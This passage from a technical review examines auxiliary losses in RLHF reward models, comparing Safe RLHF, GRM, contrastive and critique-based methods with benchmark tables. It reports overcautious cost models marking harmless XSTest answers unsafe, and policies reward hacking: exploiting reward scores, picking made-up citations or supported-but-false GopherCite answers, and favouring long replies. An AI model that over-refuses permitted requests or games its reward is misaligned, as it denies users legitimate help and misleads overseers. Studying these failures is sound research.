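Average preference accuracy rose by 0.8 points. If the test pairs had the same mix as the dataset, about half of the gain came from pairs with two safe answers, even though their safety labels don't indicate which answer is better. The safety labels may have improved the shared features a little. The model already ranked pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer well without these labels, because the preference in those pairs identifies the safe answer.

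The 0.8-point improvement could be due to chance, depending on the size of the test set. Meta pooled 1,000 held-out examples from each batch of annotations. If the two models ranked a tenth of the pairs differently, a paired test would have a standard error of 1.0 point on 1,000 pairs and 0.3 points on 10,000. Even with a large pool, 0.8 points is no more than the standard deviation between random seeds that Eisenstein and colleagues found in their summarisation reward models. Improvement in all three categories is mildly encouraging, but each category compares the same two models, so they aren't independent tests.

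The model trained with labels gave 90.4% of the unsafe answers a negative score, compared with 73.0% for the baseline, a gain in recall far too large to be noise. But the preference loss doesn't determine where zero falls among the baseline's scores. If the baseline's scores for unsafe answers followed a normal distribution, subtracting about 0.7 standard deviations from every score would also have raised its recall to 90.4%. That shift would flag more safe answers too, and recall doesn't measure those mistakes.

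A fairer comparison would set each model's threshold to wrongly flag the same share of safe answers, and then compare recall. This would show whether the labels made the model better at separating safe answers from unsafe ones or mainly put the boundary in the right place. Either result is useful to a developer who needs a usable threshold, but only better separation would suggest that the features improved.

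### Correct and incorrect solutions

The largest ranking gain from this design comes from a reward model called Eurus-RM-7B. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, built it to judge mathematics, code and logic as well as ordinary conversation. Their reasoning data contain about 460,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. On these pairs the loss is

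−log σ(r(correct) − r(incorrect)) − log σ(r(correct)) − log σ(−r(incorrect))

This is Safe RLHF's loss with the sign reversed and "correct" in place of "safe". The other training data, including 340,000 general pairs from UltraFeedback, used only the preference loss. Two good answers to an open-ended question can differ in quality, so the rejected one doesn't necessarily deserve a negative score.

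In this dataset, the preferred solution is always the correct one. The label terms therefore need no extra annotation and add nothing about the order within a pair. They only tell the model that the correct solution is good in absolute terms and the incorrect one bad. This makes the experiment a test of the loss more than of additional labels. On RewardBench, the results were:

| Loss on reasoning pairs | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
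|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference loss only | 96.4 | 59.9 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 78.3 |
| Label terms only | 96.8 | 58.5 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| Both | 96.5 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 87.0 | 82.4 |

Adding the label terms raised reasoning accuracy by 9.5 points, well beyond the uncertainty from the choice of test pairs. Hard chat rose by 5.4 points, which is only about 25 of its 456 pairs. Removing the preference loss then lowered hard chat to 58.5 and reasoning by 2.8 points. Safety and chat scored best with the label terms alone, but the three chat scores are within 0.4 points of one another.

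The label terms helped less on other benchmarks. On AutoJ, which measures agreement with human judgements, they raised accuracy from 64.2 to 67.5 on code and from 59.7 to 62.5 on mathematics, but overall accuracy fell from 65.0 to 64.5. On MT-Bench, overall accuracy barely changed, from 72.8 to 72.9. The label terms seem to help mainly on tasks with right and wrong answers.

Yuan and colleagues expected this because reasoning problems have far fewer correct answers than incorrect ones. They had also compared three methods of training policies on preferences, and the one that let the implied reward of correct solutions fall below zero produced the worst policy. But with only three methods, many other differences between them could explain the ranking.

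The gradients suggest a more specific explanation. Suppose a correct solution scores −1 and an incorrect one −4. The preference loss has an error of only 0.047, so it provides little further training signal. The label term for the correct solution still has an error of 0.731, so it keeps training the network to recognise what makes the solution correct. The label term also pushes the scores of correct solutions to every problem above the same threshold, whereas the preference loss only compares solutions to the same problem.

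But the extra terms also give reasoning data more weight. When both scores are zero, adding the terms doubles the gradient on each score, while the gradients from conversation data stay the same. Some of the reasoning gain may come from this extra weight. A simple control would be to double the preference loss on reasoning pairs without adding label terms, but Yuan and colleagues' ablation doesn't include it.

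### Can rankings push a safe answer over the line?

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the preference loss can outweigh the labels. When two answers are both safe, the loss still raises the cost of the less safe one. If that answer appears in enough comparisons, its cost could become positive even though its label is "safe".

Their counterexample fixes the cost of a very safe answer at −0.9. A second answer is also safe, but annotators consistently judge it more harmful than the first. Call its cost C, and suppose it appears in N comparisons with the first answer and has K label terms. The part of the loss that depends on C is

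−N · log σ(C + 0.9) − K · log σ(−C)

The first term pushes C up and the second pushes it down. Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance point:

N / K = σ(C) · (1 + e^(C + 0.9))

At C = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.525 × 3.718 = 1.95, so about two comparisons per label term are enough to give a safe answer a cost of +0.1. Pandit and colleagues get this ratio from a prompt with five answers, which has ten possible comparisons and five labels.

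In Safe RLHF's published loss, however, each comparison adds a label term for each of its two answers, so an answer that appears in four comparisons also has four label terms. With N = K, the equation becomes σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C), which gives C = −0.45, so the safe answer is still scored as safe. In general, its cost settles halfway between zero and the safer answer's cost, which is always negative.

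The formula in *BeaverTails* is different. It averages the label loss over single answers instead of summing it over both answers in a pair, which halves the weight of each label relative to a comparison. The counterexample then works:

| Comparisons per label term | Cost of the safe answer |
|---|---|
| 1 (Safe RLHF's formula) | −0.45 |
| 1.73 | 0 |
| 2 (BeaverTails' formula) | +0.12 |
| 4 (one label term, compared with four safer answers) | +0.70 |

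The two papers share several authors and report the same sign accuracy for the first cost model, so they may be describing the same code slightly differently. In Safe RLHF-V's version, any label weight k above about 0.58 would keep this answer's cost negative, which is one reason to publish the value of k.

The result also depends on holding the safer answer at −0.9. If training can move both costs, the second answer could have a cost of −5 and the first −10, which satisfies the comparison and both labels almost perfectly, however many comparisons there are. A real network can't always do this, because it has limited training time and must fit noisy labels and many other answers. So the counterexample shows that the loss may push the scores toward an error, but not that the error is inevitable.

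Pandit and colleagues give a second example, in which a safe answer has a cost of −0.916 and an unsafe one has a cost of 2.609. They claim that the loss is large even though the answers are in the right order, but their calculation treats the safe answer as the winner of the comparison. In Dai and colleagues' notation, the winner is the more harmful answer. When the answers are assigned that way, the total loss is only 0.44.

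### Human and XSTest checks

Pandit and colleagues propose a rival cost model that learns only from safe-or-unsafe labels, so they have an interest in how their tests turn out. They trained it on 2,500 labelled answers, starting from a chat version of Llama 2.

In one test, each of two policies answered 1,000 prompts. Both cost models judged the answers, and human experts checked the ones they passed as safe:

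| Policy | Cost model | Passed as safe | Experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Rival | 786 | 714 (90.8%) |
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 (91.5%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Rival | 898 | 842 (93.8%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 (94.3%) |

When Safe RLHF's cost model labeled an answer safe, it was correct about as often as the competing model. But experts confirmed at least 714 safe answers from the Safe RLHF policy, and the cost model labeled no more than 12% of them safe.

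Pandit and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to keywords. For example, when a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, the Safe RLHF cost model rated as unsafe an answer that suggested calling a locksmith or waiting. They also used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts designed to separate harmless requests containing alarming words from harmful ones. Human verdicts gave 0.89 for the Safe RLHF policy's answers and 0.92 for those of Pandit and colleagues' own policy. The rival model gave 0.91 and 0.96, while Safe RLHF's cost model gave 0.07 and 0.32.

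Those results are hard to reconcile with a sign accuracy of 85 to 95% on Safe RLHF's own test data. A score as low as 0.07 suggests that the model gave nearly every answer a positive cost, including polite refusals. The model may have performed poorly on unfamiliar prompts, or it may have ranked the answers reasonably but had its zero point in the wrong place for them. Comparing the models across many thresholds would distinguish these two explanations.

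The tests also don't isolate the effect of the preference loss, because the two cost models had different starting networks, training data and definitions of "unsafe". Pandit and colleagues labelled any answer with potentially harmful information as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. To test their explanation, they would have to train their own network on the same answers with and without comparisons.

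### The same problem in search and advertising

Search engines and advertisers faced this problem long before developers trained reward models for language models. An advertising system has to rank adverts and also estimate a realistic click probability for each one, because expected income depends on it. A ranking loss alone doesn't produce that probability, while a loss on single clicks doesn't directly optimise the ranking.

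Sculley (2010), in *Combined Regression and Ranking*, trained one model to do regression on single examples and ranking on pairs. At each step, the algorithm randomly picked a single example or a pair, with a fixed probability that served as the loss weight. The combined model often did about as well on each task as a model trained for that task alone. When the predicted event was rare, adding pairs sometimes improved the predictions for single examples.

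*Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) points out that different scores can minimize a standard ranking loss and a standard label loss, as in the 80%, 50% and 95% example above. The paper changes the ranking loss so that the same scores could minimize both. This gave a better trade-off on public benchmarks and improved both the ranking and the click predictions in YouTube search.

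Lin, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Ranking Loss for Recommendation with Sparse User Feedback*, explain why a ranking loss can help with classification. When clicks are rare, a model soon learns to give almost every advert a low probability, and the label loss then has very little gradient on unclicked adverts. For example, an unclicked advert with a score of −4 has a predicted probability of 1.8%, so its label error is only 0.018. If a clicked advert scores −3, the ranking loss on the pair has an error of 0.27, about 15 times as large, so the model keeps learning how the two adverts differ.

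In a reward model, this mechanism would make the preference loss help predict the label, although an auxiliary label is supposed to help predict preferences. The effect would matter most for rare labels, such as one that marks invented facts in 5% of answers. It should matter much less in BeaverTails, where more than half of the answers are unsafe.

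## Do auxiliary losses that need no extra human labels help?

Some auxiliary losses take their targets from data the developer already has. The most common one keeps training the network to predict text, as in pretraining, while it learns to score answers. These targets need no extra labeling but add little information about what people prefer, so any gain in preference prediction has to come from the network learning better features.

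### How a new head can damage old features

A reward head usually starts with random weights. The preference loss pushes the features of the preferred answer in the direction of those weights, so the first updates move useful pretrained features in a direction unrelated to preferences. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed this distortion in a simple linear network in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Training changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data, but not those of other inputs. The head adapts to the changed features, so it works badly with the unchanged ones.

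Suppose a pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is an answer's correctness in prose and x₂ its correctness in code. The right reward is twice that feature, but all the training data are prose. If the head's weight starts at 0 and training adjusts both the head and the feature in very small steps, the head's weight ends at 1.25 and the feature's weight on x₁ at 1.60. Their product is 2, so prose scores are right. The weight on x₂ is still 1, so correctness in code raises the reward by 1.25 per unit instead of 2, and another property, such as length, can more easily outweigh it.

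Training the head alone first would have set its weight to 2, leaving no error to correct by changing the features. Kumar and colleagues tested this remedy on ten image-recognition tasks with unfamiliar test images. Training only the head gave 66% accuracy on unfamiliar images and 83% on familiar ones, while training the whole network from the start gave 59% and 85%. Training the head first and then the whole network beat training the whole network from the start by 10 points on unfamiliar images and 1 point on familiar ones.

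A text-prediction loss can also limit the damage, because the original output layer predicts text well only if the features stay roughly as they were. In the example, this loss would keep the weight on x₁ near 1, so training would mostly have to change the head.

### A verifier that also predicts text

OpenAI used such a loss for a model that checks solutions to maths problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 school-level problems and sampled 100 solutions to each from it. They labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer, so the labels needed no human judgement. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict these labels. At test time, the verifier scored 100 new solutions to each problem, and the highest-scoring one became the answer.

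The verifier's loss was the squared error of its correctness prediction plus the text-prediction loss, weighted equally. Each batch contained equal amounts of data for the two losses, which meant repeating every human-written solution 100 times. The correctness prediction was the score of one reserved token in the language model's vocabulary, rescaled by two learned numbers.

Cobbe and colleagues compared this verifier with one trained only on correctness. They call adding text prediction "a strict improvement" in the share of problems solved, but they show it as a curve and don't state its size. Little of the gain probably came from new information, because verifiers started by default from the solution-writing model, which had already trained on the same human-written solutions.

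Another experiment in the paper suggests that such extra targets help largely through regularisation. By default, the verifier predicted correctness after every token of a solution, which was harder to learn than a single prediction at the end but eventually worked better and overfitted less. Adding 20% dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, brought the single-prediction verifier to about the same level. Cobbe and colleagues don't report whether dropout could also replace the text-prediction loss.

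Their verifier learned from labels for individual solutions, so the experiment doesn't measure preference accuracy. The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) applies the idea to preference pairs.

### GRM's three text losses

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the language model's output layer beside the reward head and trained both with the loss

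L = (1 − α) · L_pref + α · L_text

They tried three text losses:

- SFT (supervised fine-tuning) raises the probability of generating the preferred answer.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.
- DPO without a reference drops the comparison with the starting model, which saves memory.

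None of them needs new labels, although all three use the existing preference label to know which answer was preferred.

GRM's SFT loss can contribute noticeably to the total loss even at the default α of 0.01, because it adds up over the whole answer. The SFT loss is −log σ(0.1 · log p), where p is the probability of the entire preferred answer. For a 200-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 per token, log p is −200 and the loss is about 20. Multiplied by 0.01, it contributes 0.2 to the total, compared with 0.69 for the preference loss of an untrained model. With α = 0.1 it would contribute 2.

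Yang and colleagues derive these losses by asking for a reward model that no policy can exploit. They add a penalty equal to the highest reward, minus a KL penalty, that any policy could earn. The best policy under that objective has a known formula:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π_ref is the starting model and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Substituting the formula gives a DPO loss and, assuming preferred answers have an average reward of zero, an SFT loss. But GRM replaces π* with an output layer that has its own weights. The text loss affects the reward only through the shared features, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it prevents exploitation.

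### Familiar and unfamiliar preferences

The main experiments used gemma-2B-it and pairs from Unified-Feedback. Yang and colleagues tested each model on 8,000 held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, which contain different kinds of prompts. In the table, "Frozen" means they trained only the head, and "GRM, web and book text" is a variant whose SFT loss uses general pretraining text instead of the preferred answers.

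| Preference pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Preference loss only | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM, SFT | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Preference loss only | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM, SFT | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 40,000 | GRM, web and book text | 70.8 | 74.5 | 72.9 |
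| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Preference loss only | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM, SFT | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 400,000 | GRM, web and book text | 73.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 |

GRM beat the plain model on every test. On familiar pairs, its lead shrank from 2.9 points with 8,000 training pairs to 1.1 with 400,000, as expected under most accounts of auxiliary losses. On HHH-Alignment, the lead stayed between 6.4 and 8.4 points. This pattern fits the idea that text prediction mainly preserves features the preference data don't cover.

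The direct evidence of damaged features is weaker. With 8,000 pairs, training the whole network did worse than training the head alone on HHH-Alignment, but the two did equally well on MT-Bench. With more pairs, training the whole network did better in every comparison. Yang and colleagues didn't try Kumar and colleagues' remedy of training the head first, which takes less compute.

The web-and-book variant is more informative because its text contains nothing about which answers people prefer. With 40,000 pairs, it still produced 2.0 of the 2.7 points gained on familiar pairs, nearly all of the gain on MT-Bench, and half the gain on HHH-Alignment. Much of GRM's advantage seems to come from preserving general language ability, and some of the rest seems to come from practice on preferred answers.

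GRM's default head has a hidden layer while the plain model's is linear, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the auxiliary loss. A separate test addresses this by varying the loss's weight, α. GRM did worse on the unfamiliar sets with α = 0 (no auxiliary loss) than with a small positive α.

### Where GRM failed

RewardBench gave less consistent results. Yang and colleagues tested GRM there with both kinds of head, using α = 0.001 for the linear one. The averages were:

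| Reward model | gemma, 40,000 pairs | gemma, 400,000 | Mistral, 40,000 | Mistral, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference loss only | 64.5 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 76.3 |
| Average of three such models | 65.2 | 71.0 | 69.3 | 76.6 |
| DPO without reference, linear head | 61.7 | 70.2 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| SFT, linear head | 69.5 | 71.5 | 78.3 | 79.5 |
| DPO without reference, hidden layer | 66.6 | 70.2 | 78.6 | 78.0 |
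| SFT, hidden layer | 66.8 | 70.8 | 78.4 | 77.6 |

GRM did better than the plain model in 15 of 16 cases. The exception is the linear DPO version on gemma with 40,000 pairs, which scored 2.8 points below the plain model, while the linear SFT version scored 5.0 points above it. Nearly all of the difference between the two versions came from reasoning, where the plain model scored 64.8, the DPO version 51.2 and the SFT version 77.0. Both versions with a hidden layer also lost about 3 points on reasoning, but they gained enough on safety to offset the loss.

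A 26-point gap between two versions of one method is far larger than the choice of test pairs can explain, but unstable training could account for part of it. The plain model's scores in the SMORM paper, *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, show this instability when compared with Yang and colleagues' results. With gemma and 40,000 pairs, its average was nearly the same in both papers (64.2 in the SMORM paper and 64.5 in Yang and colleagues'), but in the SMORM paper it scored 6 points higher on safety and 6 points lower on reasoning. The ten-point gain on Mistral with 40,000 pairs calls for similar caution because it came mostly from reasoning, where label smoothing alone gave nearly as large an improvement.

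Yang and colleagues also tried a loss on the reward score, −log σ(r(preferred)), which treats every preferred answer as good. On RewardBench, it lowered gemma's average from 64.5 to 63.2 with 40,000 pairs and raised it from 68.2 to 69.8 with 400,000. This version may have had little effect because "preferred" only means better than the other answer, while a label of "correct" or "safe" applies to an answer on its own.

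### How much the weight matters

GRM's experiments show that the auxiliary loss weight, α, must be chosen carefully. With the standard text loss, −log p, and 40,000 pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment fell from 80.7 at α = 0.001 to 72.4 at α = 0.005. In the usual version, α = 0.1 was too high for the unfamiliar sets.

A later test in the SMORM paper was much less favourable. It used GRM models trained on 40,000 pairs with auxiliary-loss weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Their RewardBench averages ranged from about 45 to 65, below the plain model's at every weight. The paper attributes this to a conflict between predicting text and scoring answers.

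Three of those four weights are at or above the level that Yang and colleagues had already found too high. At a weight of 1, the 200-token answer above would contribute 20 to the total loss, about 30 times the starting preference loss, so a poor reward model is to be expected. The result at 0.01, GRM's recommended setting, is more serious because it suggests that the small gain of 2.3 points for gemma with a hidden layer may not be reliable. Yet in the same paper, with 40,000 pairs, GRM beats the plain model by 2.5 points on Unified-Feedback, 4.8 on HHH-Alignment and 3.7 on MT-Bench. The gain on those three sets has therefore held up better than the one on RewardBench.

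Evidence from larger models is mixed too. Yang and colleagues' GRM, built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for a published model with the same base and training data. However, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that among reward models derived from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, every variant with an altered loss averaged lower across benchmarks than the original Skywork model. That finding covers several kinds of altered loss and only one model series, so it doesn't directly test text prediction. In *HAF-RM*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) combined the preference loss with a loss on token probabilities, much like GRM's DPO version, and reported better reward models on five datasets.

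### Policies trained with GRM

For the policy experiments, Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a "gold" reward model, which was itself trained on all of Unified-Feedback. In best-of-n with up to 405 answers, the answers chosen by the Mistral-based GRM averaged a gold score of about 1.5, against 0.5 for the plain model. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the plain model's gold score soon began to fall while GRM's kept rising. GRM also still performed well with a quarter of the preference labels flipped at random, which supports the idea that text prediction limits how much the model fits noise.

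GPT-4o then compared the trained policies on 100 prompts. The GRM policy won 68 comparisons and lost 27 with Gemma reward models, and won 73 and lost 21 with Mistral reward models. These margins are too wide to result from chance in the selection of prompts.

The protection has limits. In the SMORM paper, reward models trained on Skywork pairs scored answers to Unified-Feedback prompts. With GRM, the gold score rose during reinforcement learning but fell in best-of-n sampling as the number of answers grew.

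### Contrasting parts of good and bad answers

A contrastive loss is meant to build new features from the same preference pairs, whereas text prediction preserves old ones. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024), Nath, Slack and colleagues at Scale AI wanted the features partway through an answer to indicate whether the answer would end well.

For each preference pair, their method draws two kinds of example:

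- The positive example is two tokens from the preferred answer, one earlier and one later.
- The negative example is one token from the preferred answer and one from the rejected answer.

The loss rewards similar features in the positive example and dissimilar ones in the negative:

L_aux = −log σ(s⁺) − log(1 − σ(s⁻))

where s⁺ and s⁻ are cosine similarities, which run from −1 to 1. The total is L_pref + 0.5 · L_aux. If both similarities are zero, L_aux is 1.386, so after weighting it equals the preference loss of an untrained model. It can't fall below 0.63, because σ(1) is only 0.731.

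In the mathematics experiment, Nath and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Code Llama model on about 258,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The contrastive loss raised AUROC by about 0.05 and 0.09 on test problems from the two training sources, and by an average of 0.04 on five other test sets.

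This gain isn't the same as a gain in preference accuracy, because the test used one solution per problem and so compared only solutions to different problems. The preference loss alone doesn't make scores comparable across problems, so some of the gain may come from making them comparable rather than from better ranking of solutions to the same problem.

On Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, the contrastive loss raised preference accuracy with Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 68.2% to 70.5%. Nath and colleagues list a single random seed for these models. If accuracy varied between seeds as much as it did in Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation models, the 2.3-point gain would be about two standard errors.

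After reinforcement learning, policies trained with the contrastive reward model were also more accurate than those trained with the plain one, by an average of 1.7 points across the seven mathematics benchmarks, weighted by benchmark size. On MATH, the harder training source, accuracy started at 43.6%, then fell to 43.4% with the plain reward model and rose to 45.1% with the contrastive one. Each figure averages four runs with narrow confidence intervals, but the runs repeated only the reinforcement learning and reused the same two reward models.

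*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) also adds a training signal in the middle of answers. Its loss keeps the rewards of neighbouring parts of an answer close together when a language model assigns the next token a high probability. The paper reports gains on RewardBench and in trained policies, but the method requires running a second model to get the probabilities.

### Written critiques

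The largest gains from language training come from models that write a critique before giving a score. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes CLoud models, which start as Llama 3 models trained to imitate critiques by the larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The models then write their own critiques of the training answers and learn from these with a preference loss plus a weighted text-prediction loss. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 4.65 points higher than ordinary reward models in average RewardBench accuracy, and the 70-billion version 5.84 points higher. Using them to choose the best of 16 answers raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, by 1.84 and 0.89 points respectively.

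These figures don't isolate the effect of the auxiliary loss. CLoud's reward head reads the written critique at test time, so the model does more computation on each answer. Unlike the ordinary reward models, it also learned from the larger model's critiques. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, likewise trained models jointly to write and check solutions, and the share of GSM8K problems solved with best-of-n rose from 73% to 93.4%. Their verifiers can also reason in words at test time. The reward model in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) also reasons in words at test time, and it scored 82.8% on RM-Bench, a test with subtle errors and misleading style.

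Removing the critiques at test time would separate the effects. Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, did this for image editing. Their model learned from 200,000 examples with preference labels and critiques by GPT-5, but at test time it used only the reward head. They kept the images, labels and architecture fixed and changed only the text:

| Text in the auxiliary loss | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
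|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Descriptions of the images | 82.3 | 67.1 |
| Critiques, shuffled between examples | 68.3 | 59.2 |
| Critiques written without seeing the original score | 84.0 | 68.2 |
| Critiques written with the original score | 85.1 | 69.3 |

Critiques raised accuracy by 5.9 and 4.1 points even though the model wrote nothing at test time. Showing GPT-5 the original score made little difference, so the critiques didn't help merely by repeating the label. Plain descriptions gave about half the gain. Shuffled critiques greatly reduced accuracy, which rules out the possibility that any well-written text would have helped.

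The result with shuffled critiques is compatible with GRM's success with web and book text. A shuffled critique is a false statement about the images it is paired with, and the text loss had a weight of 0.7. GRM used genuine general text and gave its loss a far smaller weight. GRM's gains also came without extra labels, whereas GPT-5's critiques are extra labels from a stronger model, even though they need no human annotators.

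## Can an auxiliary target distort the reward a policy is trained on?

Preference accuracy is measured on pairs of answers collected before the policy is trained on the reward. Training then pushes the policy toward answers with unusually high scores, and the test set may contain few answers like them. An auxiliary target can therefore raise accuracy on the test pairs and still make the reward a worse training signal.

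An auxiliary target could distort the reward in three ways. The auxiliary label may measure the wrong thing. The shared features may represent a shortcut, such as length, which the reward head then uses. Or the developer may add the auxiliary output to the reward, which gives the policy a second score to exploit.

### Why test pairs can miss the problem

Suppose 1% of a language model's answers contain a made-up citation, and the reward model gives those answers its highest scores. About 2% of random test pairs include exactly one such answer, so ranking all of these pairs wrongly lowers accuracy by only about 2 points. If an auxiliary loss caused this error but added 3 points of accuracy on other pairs, test accuracy would still rise. But in best-of-n sampling with n = 100, at least one answer contains a made-up citation 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100), and the reward model then selects such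 an answer.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that test data can't always show whether removing one unwanted feature, such as length, from a reward will work. The paper constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, and varies only the policy's starting model. The correction works in one case. In another, it improves the answers but changes a second unwanted feature. In the other two, it makes the answers no better or worse. Any score computed on the test data is the same in all four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every test answer.

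The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results, which suggests that test pairs are usually informative.

Accuracy also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged, but in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. If an auxiliary loss shrinks the gaps between scores, the policy will drift less from the starting model and may show less reward hacking, even though the reward model ranks answers no better. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model, rather than at the same penalty, avoids this problem.

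### A label that measures the wrong thing

GopherCite provides the clearest example of a label that doesn't fully capture what its developers wanted. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite's reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs. The auxiliary label was a single yes or no for whether an answer was both plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and supported (the quotation was enough to show the whole answer was true).

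They tested the system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The reward model picked the best of 16 answers to each question, and raters judged the chosen answers twice. One check used the quotation and asked whether the answer was supported and plausible. The other hid the quotation and compared the answer with TruthfulQA's own lists of correct and incorrect answers. The results, in percent, were:

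| System | Supported and plausible | Truthful and informative | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, the original language model | – | 21.2 | 31.0 | 82.2 |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 59.3 | 22.2 | 22.4 | 96.9 |

On TruthfulQA, 59.3% of GopherCite's answers were supported and plausible but only 22.4% were truthful, so at least 36.9% were supported and plausible but untrue. GopherCite was also less truthful than Gopher. Part of that drop may come from its training to always attempt an answer, because TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as truthful but uninformative.

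When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gave the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, but not true. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered that they burn the houses, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

Raters were told to mark an answer as not supported if they knew it was false, so these verdicts went against their instructions. Menick and colleagues report that raters' comments showed they understood the difference. They also point to a deeper problem with the format, which is that a truthful answer has nothing to quote if no web page states that Red Bull can't make people grow wings. GopherCite did correctly answer that people use all of their brain, because articles debunking the 10% myth exist.

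The example shows a flaw in the criterion, but it doesn't show that the auxiliary loss caused the false answers. Raters also used support and plausibility to choose the better answer in each pair, so the preference loss taught the same criterion. The model that wrote the answers had trained only on examples that raters marked as supported and plausible, so even a reward model with no auxiliary loss would have chosen among answers in this format. To isolate the effect of the auxiliary loss, Menick and colleagues would have needed to train a second reward model without it, let both choose from the same 16 answers, and compare how often the chosen answers were true.

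Another result suggests that training on the auxiliary label didn't fully prevent a decline even in the property the label measured. On questions asking for explanations, the policy trained with reinforcement learning gave a smaller share of plausible answers as the reward model chose from more candidates. This result also lacks a comparison without the auxiliary loss.

### Giving length its own head

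An accurate auxiliary label can still distort the reward if the same shortcut predicts both the label and the preferences. For example, if supported answers tend to be long, the auxiliary loss may strengthen the features that represent length, and the policy then learns to write longer answers whether or not they are better supported.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, use a second head to do the opposite and take length out of the reward. Their model has a quality head Q and a length head L on the same features. The preference loss applies to the sum of the two scores:

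−log σ(Q(preferred) + L(preferred) − Q(rejected) − L(rejected))

A second loss separates them:

|corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length)

Here corr is the Pearson correlation across a training batch. This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when Q is uncorrelated with length and L is perfectly correlated with it. The length head helps explain the raters' choices during training, and the developer then discards it and trains the policy on Q alone. Because raters do tend to choose longer answers, Q could predict their preferences less accurately than the full model and still be a better reward.

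To test ODIN, Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained many policies with different settings. A language model compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model, and they plotted the scores against average answer length. Each score is 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. At a given length, the best ODIN policies scored higher than the best policies trained with an ordinary reward model, under both reinforcement learning algorithms they tried. This held even when they searched more settings for the ordinary model, including a length penalty and a cap on the reward.

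Comparing answers of the same length is a sensible way to keep the judge's bias toward long answers from affecting the result, but the judge and the reward model may still share other biases, such as a bias toward confident wording or neat formatting.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found that ODIN only partly removes length bias. In its best-of-n tests, ODIN mostly shifted choices towards medium-length answers, not short ones. A loss based on correlation would allow this. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation between score and length is zero, but the reward model always picks the 200-token answer.

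Pooling answers to different prompts can hide a bias too. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method that corrects for length after training. On the AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, as best-of-n does, the four strongest models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, the correlation was stronger than before. They didn't retest ODIN, but its loss also pools answers to different prompts, so it could have the same weakness.

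### Training features to hide a signal

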